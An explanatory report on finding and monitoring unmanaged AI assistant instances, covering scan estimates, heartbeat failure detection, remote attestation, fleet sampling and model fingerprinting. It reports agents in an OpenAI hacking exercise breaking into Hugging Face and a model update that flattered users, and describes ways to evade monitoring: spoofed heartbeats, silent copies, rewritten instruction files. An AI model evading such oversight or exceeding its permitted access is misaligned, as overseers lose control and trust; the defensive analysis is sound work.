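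Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned Ollama's default port across all IPv4 addresses every day for a year, apart from three days when the collection failed. They requested the version and model list from each server that answered, and sent no prompts. They found servers at 16,059 addresses on the last day, 13 February 2026, and at 152,137 over the year. About a quarter of the addresses (26.4%) appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. On an average day about 775 addresses arrived and 761 left, so the total looked steady even though about 6% of the addresses changed each day.

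SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of all observations. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers somebody could switch off today.

Counting addresses also gives only a rough count of machines. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of hijacked computers, describes two sources of error. Several machines in an office can share one public address, which makes the count too low. An internet provider may also give one machine a new address every few days, which makes a count taken over a long period too high. The study uses daily averages to limit the second error, but they don't correct the first.

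The invented fleet shows how large the sharing error can be. If each customer's office has one public address, the 800 visible assistants share only 80 addresses. A scan of every port could find all 800, but a scan of port 18789 alone could find at most 80, because only one program can answer on a given port at each address.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners upgraded old versions. For five security flaws, they rechecked on the last day every address whose Ollama version was too old to include the fix. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The true upgrade rate may be somewhat higher, since a machine that upgraded and then changed address counts as having disappeared. Still, the overall share of old versions can fall a good deal even if few owners upgrade, because new servers arrive with newer software and old ones disappear.

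Finding a server doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type for 19% of hosts, and Xu and colleagues found no registered hostname for 57% of addresses. The two studies also differ on where the servers are. SentinelLABS puts 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, including home internet providers. Xu and colleagues, who relied on hostnames, could place fewer than 10% on home or telecom networks, though many of the addresses without hostnames may be on them.

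When a server is rented, the hosting company knows who pays for it. Xu and colleagues calculate that ten hosting providers accounted for 46.69% of their observations, and recommend that providers warn their own customers. That seems more promising than contacting owners one at a time, because many of the addresses would have changed before the warnings arrived.

### Estimating how many the scans missed

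Hunt.io found fewer copies than Censys had found three days earlier, although it searched for more titles and the software was spreading quickly. The two companies' scans probably reached different machines. A method called capture-recapture uses two incomplete lists like these to estimate how many machines are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked.

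Suppose one scan of the invented fleet finds 400 assistants, a second finds 300, and 150 are in both. Half of the second group was therefore already in the first. If the second group is typical of the fleet, the first scan must have found about half of the whole fleet, which makes the total about 800. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two groups and m for the overlap:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 150 = 800

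The scans found 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 different assistants, so the estimate implies that another 250 were within reach but escaped both. If the two scans had nothing in common, the formula would divide by zero. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), which applies the method to visitors of hidden websites, uses a version by Chapman that avoids this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (401 × 301) / 151 − 1 ≈ 798

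The usual 95% range around that estimate runs from about 730 to 870. This range accounts only for chance, and the error can be much larger if the method's assumptions are wrong.

No scan can find the 200 hidden assistants, so they are in neither group and do not affect the formula's result. More scans would bring the estimate closer to 800 rather than to the actual total of 1,000.

The method also assumes that being in one scan makes an assistant no more likely to be in the other. In practice, both scans may favour the same machines. Say 400 of the 800 visible assistants are on computers that run day and night, and the other 400 are on computers that staff switch off in the evening. The first scan finds 350 of the always-on group and 50 of the others. The second finds 270 and 30. Within each group, the overlap we would expect by chance is:

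350 × 270 / 400 + 50 × 30 / 400 = 236.25 + 3.75 = 240

The scans still find 400 and 300 assistants, but with 240 in common the estimate drops to 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. Since the scans found 460 assistants between them, the administrator would think that only 40 visible assistants remained to be found, when there are actually 340.

If the administrator knows which computers stay on, estimating the two groups separately corrects the error on average. But the second group's overlap would be only about four machines, so its estimate would be imprecise. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 500, and an overlap of five would give 300.

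Assistants that come and go have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) describes capture-recapture for computer networks whose membership doesn't change during the count. Suppose 30 of the 150 assistants that would have appeared in both scans change address between them. Those 30 then look new in the second scan, the overlap falls to 120, and the estimate becomes 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000. This matches the true size of the fleet only by luck, and the administrator would have no way of knowing that it does.

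A better approach is to compare a scan with a list made in some other way, such as the reporting server's log, which can include hidden assistants because they can send heartbeats too. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 assistants still send heartbeats, and hidden ones are as likely to do so as visible ones. If the first scan finds 400 assistants and 360 of those are in the log, the estimate is 900 × 400 / 360 = 1,000, which includes the hidden ones. The scan's bias towards visible machines doesn't distort the estimate as long as every assistant is equally likely to be in the log. The administrator would have to match each scanned assistant to its log entry, which is awkward when ten of them share an office address. Outsiders can't use this method on OpenClaw because they have no such log.

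### What companies report about unknown agents

In a survey of 418 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 82% had found AI agents they had not known about, yet 68% claimed high visibility of the agents in their organisations. If everyone answered both questions, at least half gave both answers (82 + 68 − 100 = 50).

Those two answers can be consistent, because an organisation that searches carefully is more likely to find an unknown agent and may afterwards have good reason to think it knows which agents it has. Some of the 18% who found none may never have looked. The survey counts organisations with at least one discovery, so a bank that found one forgotten test agent counts the same as one that found 500. The number of unknown agents, and their share of all agents, therefore can't be calculated from it.

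Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. This is probably the more important result for orphaned instances, because it reflects organisations' routine practice and depends less on how hard anyone has searched.

The alliance ran a separate survey of 228 respondents on who owns agents' access to company systems, so the two surveys can't show whether the organisations that found unknown agents are also the ones where nobody is clearly responsible for them.

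### Identifiers and registers

Searching would matter less if agents identified themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the people and services dealing with an agent that it is an AI, and can also include which system it is or who is responsible for it. More detail makes an identifier more useful to investigators but reveals more about the user. The paper also considers agents that people run for themselves, where no single company sees all the activity. Companies that supply computing power or online services could help make that activity visible.

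Companies have since built parts of this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" with its name, its provider and what it can do, so that other agents can find it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents entries in the directory a company already uses for staff accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a website can confirm where a request came from. These systems help with agents whose makers or owners take part, but an OpenClaw copy on somebody's old laptop can remain unlisted.

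A register has the same limit, because it contains only the agents that someone has entered. An employee who installed an assistant without asking is unlikely to register it, and a criminal has good reason not to. Even an honest owner may end up with two instances under one entry, because a copy can keep the original's identifier.

Services could encourage registration by refusing agents that have no valid identifier. A mail provider, for example, could require one before it lets a program read a mailbox. This would block unregistered assistants that connect openly as programs. It would work less well on an assistant that uses its owner's browser, where the owner has already logged in and the activity can look like a person's. A strict rule might also push more owners to run their assistants through a browser.

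Scans and registers are most useful together. Suppose the two scans found 550 assistants, and the administrator finds 440 of them on the inherited list. The list then covers 80% of the assistants found, and the other 110 need to be assigned an owner or shut down. The list may cover a different share of the 200 hidden assistants, since the technicians who set up those offices may have kept better or worse records. Some entries on the list may match nothing in either scan. Some of those assistants will be hidden, some switched off and some removed long ago.

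## Telling why an assistant has stopped reporting

Suppose each of the 1,000 assistants in the invented fleet should send the company's server one heartbeat a day, a short message with little more than the assistant's identifier and the time. One Tuesday, no heartbeat arrives from an assistant in a dentist's office. The cause may be harmless, such as a computer that nobody turned on, or serious, such as an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

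| What happened | Is the assistant still working? | What else could reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody switched the computer off | No | Nothing on the computer answers, and its requests to the model stop |
| The network failed, or a firewall blocks the report | Perhaps. The firewall may block only the reporting server, and a local model needs no connection | Other assistants in the same office often go silent at the same time |
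| The runtime crashed | No, but its credentials are still on the disk | The computer still answers, but requests to the model stop |
| Somebody turned the reporting off | Yes | Requests to the model continue |
| Somebody moved the assistant, or copied it and shut down the original | Yes, on another computer | Requests to the model come from a new address |

The model provider's records can help with the 700 assistants that call a hosted model. But if many share one account, the bill shows only their combined use. The 300 that run open weights leave no such record, so the administrator may have to phone the office.

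### Why waiting longer does not settle it

A natural rule might be to treat an assistant as no longer running if it hasn't reported for a few days. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) examines how far such a rule can work when there is no upper limit on how long a message or a computation takes.

With a timeout of three days, a server can't distinguish a computer that breaks on Monday from one that works normally but whose message takes four days to arrive. The server receives nothing from either for the first three days, so any rule that suspects the first computer must also suspect the second. A longer timeout doesn't help, because a message could take longer still. Networks rarely delay a message for four days, but a closed laptop can have the same effect if its report goes out only when somebody opens the lid.

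A failure detector, in Chandra and Toueg's sense, is a program that keeps a list of the computers or processes it suspects of having crashed. It may make mistakes and later correct them. They judge it by two properties, each of which comes in stronger and weaker forms:

- Completeness, in the strong form, means that every process that crashes eventually comes under permanent suspicion from every process that is still working.
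- Accuracy, in the strong form, means that no process comes under suspicion before it crashes.

A detector can be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none, but neither approach is useful. A shorter timeout finds dead machines sooner but causes more healthy ones to be suspected. Chandra and Toueg show that if delays have no limit, no program can guarantee both completeness and even a very weak form of accuracy, in which at least one healthy process eventually stops being suspected.

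In practice they recommend a timeout that adjusts. If a report arrives from a machine on the list of suspects, the detector removes the machine from the list and lengthens its timeout. In the invented fleet, a receptionist's laptop that is on three days a week would soon have a timeout of several days. This reduces false alarms, but it would also give an intruder on that laptop several days before anyone investigated missing reports. An intruder could also delay reports to lengthen the timeout.

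Chandra and Toueg also insist that a wrong suspicion should not stop a healthy process from doing its work. This is a good reason for an administrator to respond to silence with a phone call before doing anything drastic. They mention an older system, Isis, that instead forced any suspected process to crash, which made every suspicion correct. A lease, which is permission to run that expires unless it is renewed, has a similar effect because an assistant that stays silent is eventually shut down.

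### False alarms in the invented fleet

Suppose somebody has tampered with five of the 1,000 assistants and turned off their reporting. The other 995 are healthy, but each has a 5.5% chance of missing its report on any given day, because of staff holidays, software updates or bad connections. If the administrator investigates every assistant that misses one day, the expected number of false alarms is:

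995 × 0.055 ≈ 55

The five real cases and about 55 false alarms leave administrators with about 60 assistants to investigate, of which only one in 12 has a real problem. There are about 55 false alarms again the next day, many from different machines, and few administrators would keep investigating them for long.

Waiting for three missed days in a row looks far better. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a healthy assistant misses three days running is 0.055 × 0.055 × 0.055, or about 1 in 6,000. Across the fleet:

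995 × 0.055³ ≈ 0.17

The administrator would then see the five real cases and about one false alarm every six days, but those five could do damage unnoticed for two more days.

But misses are often not independent, because a computer that is off on Monday for a holiday is probably off on Tuesday as well. Suppose two of the 100 offices close for a week and their 20 computers are switched off. By the third day the rule flags those 20 along with the five real cases, so only about one flag in five is real. This can't be detected from the average miss rate, because about 55 healthy assistants may miss a report every day whether they are different machines each time or include the same 20 all week.

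An eight-day rule would avoid false alarms from a week's holiday, but it would give an intruder more than a week before anyone investigated, and it would still raise false alarms when an office closed for a fortnight. It is easier to find out why the 20 are silent. They are in two offices, so two phone calls could account for all of them and leave the administrator with the five that need investigating.

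### False reports and silent copies

All these rules detect tampering only if it stops the assistant's reports. A heartbeat shows only that the sender had the right credential. An intruder with full access to the computer could copy that credential, replace the assistant with another program and use a short script to keep sending the daily report. Chandra and Toueg's definitions don't cover this case, because their failure detectors look for processes that have stopped, not ones that send false messages.

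A copy can be harder still to notice. If someone copies an assistant's files to a rented server and turns off the copy's reporting, the original still reports every day from the dentist's office. The monitoring server still receives all 1,000 heartbeats it is set up to check for, so no timeout can detect the copy.

If the copy reports, it will probably use the original's identifier, so the server can check for two reports where there should be one. A stronger measure is to sign each report with a key that cannot leave the computer. According to Apple, a Mac with an Apple processor can create such a key using secrets unique to its security chip, so the key does not work on any other machine. A copy elsewhere could not sign reports as the original, but it could still read the dentist's mail with a stolen password unless the mail service also required the key.

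Software can use a genuine key without being genuine itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. Remote attestation is meant to address this by using the computer's hardware to confirm what software is running.

### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the general design. On an ordinary PC, the steps are roughly these:

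1. As the computer starts, code built into it calculates a hash of the next program to load. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if anybody alters the program. That program then measures the next one in the same way before starting it, and so on up to the core of the operating system. The chain can continue to an application, such as the assistant's runtime. The computer stores each result where the later programs can't change it.
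2. The company's server sends a challenge, which is a number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The security chip signs the stored measurements together with the challenge, using a private key that other software cannot read. An intruder can't reuse a signed statement from last week, because it would contain the wrong challenge.
4. The server checks that the signature traces back to a manufacturer it trusts and that the challenge is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

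If everything matches, the server can confirm that a particular kind of chip recorded the approved software, but not that the software is behaving well or is still unchanged. Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements may be much older than the signature, and that the computer's state can change immediately after signing. For example, if a computer starts cleanly on Monday and an intruder breaks into a running program on Wednesday, a check of its start-up measurements on Thursday can still succeed.

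A further difficulty with AI assistants is that the same runtime can do quite different things depending on the text files that hold its instructions and memory. An intruder could rewrite those files without changing the runtime's measurement. Measuring the files as well would catch the change, but an assistant adds to its memory every day, so the company would have no fixed list to compare it with. A malicious email can also mislead an assistant whose files have not been tampered with.

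A failed check, like a missing heartbeat, does not identify the problem. Apple lists a network fault, a compromised device and counterfeit hardware among the possible causes, and says there is no trustworthy way to find out which it was. The device is the only source of information, and a compromised device may send false reports. Apple suggests lowering a device's trust score after a failure, which can lead to a manual investigation or a loss of access.

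### Which computers support it

Gamers have more experience with remote attestation than most owners of AI assistants do. According to Blizzard's *Call of Duty* support page, PC players of *Black Ops 7* must switch on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot, which allows only trusted software to load at start-up. Xbox Wire's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) explains that remote attestation then lets a game company check from outside that a PC went through the expected start-up steps. These steps matter because cheating software, like an intruder's, has an advantage if it loads before the program that looks for it.

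Many newer PCs have the necessary chip because Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0 (Trusted Computing Group, *Using a TPM to bolster anti-cheat measures in gaming*). However, the gaming system checks Windows and its start-up, so a company that wanted to check an assistant's runtime would have to extend the chain of measurements itself. The checks can also have flaws. Techopedia reports claims that players could bypass the *Call of Duty* protections, though the publisher, Activision, replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability.

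On Macs, Apple's system requires an Apple processor and macOS 14 or later. It can confirm properties such as the serial number, the operating system version and whether certain built-in protections are on, but Apple's list of these properties does not include the other programs on the machine. The system could therefore confirm that a Mac mini is genuine and has those protections on, but not that its copy of OpenClaw is unaltered. The request for confirmation normally comes from an organisation's device-management service, which a Mac mini in someone's home is unlikely to have.

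Apple's servers have also limited each device to one fresh attestation every seven days through the management service, which is too infrequent to replace a daily heartbeat. Apple advises organisations to request one when something has changed, and occasionally at random. Old laptops and cheap hobby computers may have no suitable chip.

### Attesting the agent as well as the computer

Researchers have started to extend attestation to agents themselves, mostly on rented servers. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents inside a protected area of an Amazon server. They wanted to let a stranger chatting with an agent confirm that its replies had gone through a particular safety filter.

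The protected area first loads and measures a public program that contains the filter, then loads the owner's agent, which stays private. For each reply, Amazon's system signs a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and the answer. The user can check this statement without seeing the agent's instructions. In tests, the researchers altered the filter's code ten times and the signed statement and the reply 100 times each, and the check caught every change.

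Running the filter and the agent this way took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second. Cost is a bigger obstacle. The test server costs $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while a small server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). Someone who rents the cheapest server and then forgets about it is unlikely to have paid 18 times as much for attestation.

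Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. One of the filters they tried, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Because the filter is public, a dishonest owner can also practise getting past it. The system never measures the agent itself, so a flaw in the surrounding program might let the agent bypass the filter.

Other designs measure more. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system whose signed report covers the agent's code, its model, the user's input and the result. To save time, Omega measures only components it has not measured before. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) against approved versions just before the agent runs. This check could catch an intruder who rewrote the instructions, but so far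 it has only been simulated. It happens once, when a request first enters the system, and produces no signed report that an outsider could verify.

Such reports also have no settled format. In *EAT-AI-Agents*, a single-author draft, Messous (2026) notes that an existing internet standard for attestation has no entries specific to AI, and proposes some.

Hosted models are a problem for all of these designs. *VET Your Agent* (2025) explains that a protected area works well for an agent that runs an open-weight model locally, but an agent that calls a hosted model would need the provider to change its servers. In the invented fleet, the check would therefore not cover the model for 700 of the 1,000 assistants. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) adds that outside tools, such as a search service or a mail system, are also outside the protected area.

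Other research tries to identify which model produced a given text. A trusted copy of the model often gives different words for the same input, so looking for an exact match is unreliable. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which one model, with random choice turned off, gave 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs of the same input. *DiFR* therefore measures how closely a text fits what the claimed model would write. From 300 tokens (words or parts of words), this method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a compressed, cheaper version.

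Cryptographic methods have become faster too, though often by proving less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds about a tenth of a second of work after the model has answered, compared with 803 seconds for the earlier zkLLM. The newer method does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the steps and does not establish whether every calculation it would accept produces the same words.

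With these methods, the administrator could detect that somebody had swapped the model. They would not reveal an intruder who changed only the instructions, because the model would still be the right one. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closer to what the administrator wants to know. It describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of the job it has permission to do. But AEGIS is for agents on shared supercomputers, where one operator can watch all the machines, which a company with assistants in 100 customers' offices cannot do.

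### The case against compulsory reporting

Since voluntary reports miss so much, a government or a developer might want to require every assistant to report, including those on private computers. Users could not turn off these compulsory reports, whereas OpenClaw's users can now turn off even its daily check for new versions.

Even a plain heartbeat reveals something about the people near the computer. A daily report from an office shows which days it is open, and one from a home computer may show when the family is on holiday. The sender's internet address gives a rough location. Attestation reveals much more. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can expose a device's inner state and details about its users, giving a blood pressure monitor as an example. They also point out that knowing which devices run weak software helps attackers choose targets. A central register of assistants would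 be especially valuable to thieves because it would include machines that internet scans cannot reach.

Whoever runs the checks may also ask for more than they need. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, call this a coercive use of attestation. A service could demand measurements, lasting identifiers or manufacturer details that the device would not otherwise disclose, and use them to recognise the device later. A later version of their draft, *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), says people often treat such data as technical security information and overlook how private it can be.

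Gamers have already raised some of these concerns. Sims reports in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud* that the new checks contact Microsoft's servers when a PC starts, and that similar security features already limit some games to Windows. Players who dislike this can choose another game, but if reporting were a legal duty, the owner of an assistant could avoid it only by giving up the assistant. If the law also required approved software, it could prevent people from using their own modified versions of OpenClaw.

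The argument for compulsory reporting is that a neglected assistant can harm strangers, who never agreed to the risk either. That is a fair reason to expect reports from a company that installs assistants in other people's offices. It is a weaker reason to require them from private computers, because reporting would work worst where the danger is greatest. Careful owners would comply, but an intruder could send false reports and a hidden copy would send none.

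Several designs reduce the intrusion. Apple leaves out the serial number and hardware identifier when people enrol their own devices through User Enrolment. Birkholz and colleagues describe Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. They also describe a "passport" arrangement, in which a separate checker examines the device's measurements and gives it a signed result to present to other services. Those services may need to receive only confirmation that the device passed, although the checker still receives the details. The device can request proof that the checker is trustworthy before sending it the measurements.

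But anonymity makes it harder to keep track of a fleet. If 1,000 assistants send 940 anonymous reports in a day, the administrator cannot tell which assistants are missing or whether one reported twice. A compromise would be to give each computer a random number that it uses only with this server. The administrator could then see that number 417 had stopped reporting, but would not know whom to contact.

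Owners could also have their assistants report to the owner's own phone or computer, so that no company or government received the reports. This would suit an owner who has forgotten about an assistant on a Mac mini in the basement. If the owner had died, nobody would see the warnings unless the owner had named someone else to receive them.

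## Checking behaviour across many copies

An assistant that reports every day may still be misbehaving. To learn what the 1,000 assistants in the invented fleet are doing, the administrator has to test them or read their records, which would take too long to do thoroughly for all of them. How far the results for a few assistants apply to the rest depends on what the two groups have in common.

### Why copies of one model behave differently

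Two assistants with identical weights can act quite differently if they have different tools or prompts. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) gives this variation as one reason to watch agents in use as well as test them before release.

Testing a model in one runtime is a poor guide to what it will do in another, because its behaviour can depend heavily on the runtime and its standing instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's runtime and standing instructions.

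Memory also makes copies behave differently. An assistant that has saved a stranger's malicious instruction in its notes may follow it again weeks later, while another copy in the next office never received that instruction.

Copies may also run different versions of a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the previous version because outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the 700 hosted assistants in the invented fleet used a model like that, they could all switch to a new version on one day and back on another. The 300 local ones would stay on whatever version a technician had installed.

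People who run a model themselves can also alter it. They may compress it to fit a cheaper computer, usually by storing each weight less precisely, or train it further on their own documents. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can make a model less safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is ordinary and harmless. A dental supplier that trained a copy on its old letters might unintentionally end up with an assistant that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

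### Why they can also fail together

Chan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model can have the same weaknesses. If a malicious email tricks one of the 700 hosted assistants, it will probably trick many of the others. The provider of a hosted model can correct a flaw for everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a correction to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

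Every copy that uses a model shares the model's faults, so running 1,000 different tests on one copy will reveal more of these faults than running the same test on 1,000 copies. The administrator can find a fault in one assistant's memory only by checking that assistant. It therefore makes sense to test one copy of each model version at length, and then give a shorter test to a sample of the assistants in customers' offices.

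### How many copies to check

Suppose a share p of the copies has a fault. The chance that a randomly chosen copy is healthy is 1 − p, and the chance that n copies are all healthy is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty copy, the administrator needs to bring the chance of missing them all down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault in 1% of copies, n is 298.1, so the administrator has to check 299 copies. If none of them has the fault, the administrator can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the fleet has it.

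The formula is for a very large fleet. In a fleet of 1,000 with ten faulty copies, each healthy copy the administrator checks raises the share of faulty copies among those left, so 258 checks are enough.

| Share of copies with the fault | Checks needed in a very large fleet | Checks needed in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 |

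Checking a sample of assistants works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare ones. If an intruder has taken over one of 1,000 assistants, the administrator would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Small groups need a proportionally larger sample. If 1% of the 300 open-weight assistants have a fault, only three copies have it, and the administrator would have to check 189 of the 300. A random sample of 258 from the whole fleet would include only about 77 open-weight assistants.

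These numbers also depend on a check always revealing the fault. Suppose a faulty assistant misbehaves on one task in ten. A one-task check would miss the fault 90% of the time, and a ten-task check would still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In a very large fleet, the administrator would need about 459 ten-task checks, rather than 299, to detect a fault in 1% of copies.

### When copies share an office

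The ten assistants in one office probably resemble one another, because the same technician may have set them up and the same malicious email may have reached them all. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 when assistants in one office are no more alike than assistants in different offices, and 1 when the ten are either all faulty or all healthy.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the administrator saves on travel by checking all ten assistants at each office visited. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance reduces the value of the sample:

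1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 299 checks are then equivalent to about 299 / 5.5 ≈ 54 independent ones, which have only about a 42% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of copies. This is an approximation, because the design effect strictly describes how precisely a sample measures a share, rather than how likely it is to find a fault.

In the extreme case, all ten faulty assistants are in one office. If there are 100 offices with ten assistants each, an administrator who checks every assistant at 30 offices has a 30% chance of finding the faulty ones. Checking three assistants at every office takes the same 300 checks and is certain to find the fault. If the ten faulty assistants are in ten different offices, either plan has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. When the checks can run over the internet, there is little reason not to spread them across all the offices.

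### When some copies do not answer

Suppose the administrator asks all 1,000 assistants, rather than a sample, to run a test and send back the result. Of these, 940 return clean results and 60 return nothing. The administrator can't conclude that none of the assistants has a fault, because any or all of the 60 might have one. If the clean results are accurate, the faulty share is between 0% and 6%.

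More results from the 940 would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the other 60. Those 60 may differ from the rest, since an intruder has a good reason to block the test.

The administrator can narrow the range by choosing 20 of the 60 at random and doing whatever it takes to check them, including driving to the offices. If seven of the 60 were faulty, a random 20 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. So if all 20 are healthy, the administrator can be about 95% confident that at most six of the 60 are faulty, which is 0.6% of the fleet. This works only if the administrator reaches all 20, because replacing the difficult ones with offices that answer the phone would again leave out the assistants that are hard to reach.

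### Finding out which model is running

The administrator may also want to know whether each of the 300 open-weight assistants still runs the model that the company installed. Remote attestation can help on computers that support it. Otherwise, the simplest check is to hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash of the original. A match means the file is the right one, but a mismatch could mean that it is either a compressed version of the right model or a different model.

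Researchers have developed several ways to recognise a model after somebody has altered it, mostly to help developers prove that others have copied their work. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are properties that identify a model or a single copy of it. Some watermarks are hidden patterns in the model's text, added by the software that picks the words, so anyone running their own copy can turn them off. Other watermarks are part of the model's weights and are harder to remove.

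A fingerprint can be a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer in an unusual way. An auditor can ask it through a chat window, without access to any files. However, the fingerprint may not survive changes to the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes further training, compression, pruning (removing parts of a model) and merging (combining the weights of two models) as the main tests of whether it does. Further training has been the most common test, so a fingerprint with good published results may have had little testing against the other changes.

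The results vary a great deal between methods:

- In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), fingerprints survived compression, and most survived further training on two sets of data.
- *CTCC* (2025) found that an existing fingerprint called ProFlingo coped poorly with pruning, although it did better with merging and further training.
- In *FPEdit* (2025), fewer fingerprints survived as researchers mixed in more of a model that had none. One method, UTF, kept all of its fingerprints in every mixture, probably because it relies on rare pieces of text that the other model had hardly learned.
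- *EverTracer* (2025) warns that someone can use merging to combine the abilities of two models and erase a fingerprint at the same time.

All four papers propose fingerprints of their own and report good results for them, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Heritage inference compares two models to work out whether one descends from the other, without needing a secret question. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These methods can fail too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested two methods that compare weights, using a score that should be close to 1 for related models. After pruning, one method's score fell almost to zero and the other's stayed below 0.58. Both scores also dropped for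 some models after extensive further training. The paper's own method scored close to 1 for every model with further training.

That result is useful to a developer trying to prove theft, but a method that gives the same score before and after further training can't show an administrator that somebody has trained away the model's safeguards. The hash detects any change to the file, and heritage inference can then show whether the altered file still comes from the right model.

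An auditor who can't see a hosted model's weights can compare its outputs with those of the genuine model. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and the auditor gets 55 "yes" answers from 100 attempts. Chance typically moves the percentage by about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), so a gap of 15 points would be very unusual for the genuine model. The auditor has to send the question directly to the model, because an assistant's instructions and memory could easily shift the answers by that much. Real methods such as DiFR use far more information from each answer.

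Casper and colleagues also describe proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to show that a model went through a particular training process. This method needs the developer's cooperation.

### Signals for developers who cannot read logs

The administrator can phone the customers, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it and receives no logs from downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people misuse similar hosted models, on the assumption that people try the same things with downloaded ones. They also suggest testing the modified versions that people publish and sharing warnings of incidents between developers.

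These signals can reveal a type of misuse, but they rarely identify a particular copy. They also miss some of the people a developer would most like to know about, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a hosted model that keeps logs and needn't publish a modified version. Even published versions are hard to track. Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that websites hosting models struggle to find the ones that break their rules.

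Download figures are also a weak signal of how many copies are in use. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. But one person may download a model many times, and a company may download it once and run it on 100 computers.

Cloud companies and online services can see some of what the developer can't, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In the invented fleet, a mail provider could notice that an assistant had suddenly sent 5,000 messages. A cloud company couldn't see the 300 local models, which run on customers' own hardware, and would have little reason to look closely at a single $5 server.

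A developer can learn more about a model before it releases the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then more people could use it over the internet, and the developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it, although later users may want it for other things.

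Even the provider of a hosted model may have few logs to read. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud companies let business customers turn off message logging, provided the messages are screened automatically as they arrive. Even with this option, Google kept logs for 72 hours. Because the screening is immediate, it is better suited to catching clear rule violations than harm that builds up over weeks or involves many agents.

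### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face incident all ran on OpenAI's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another.

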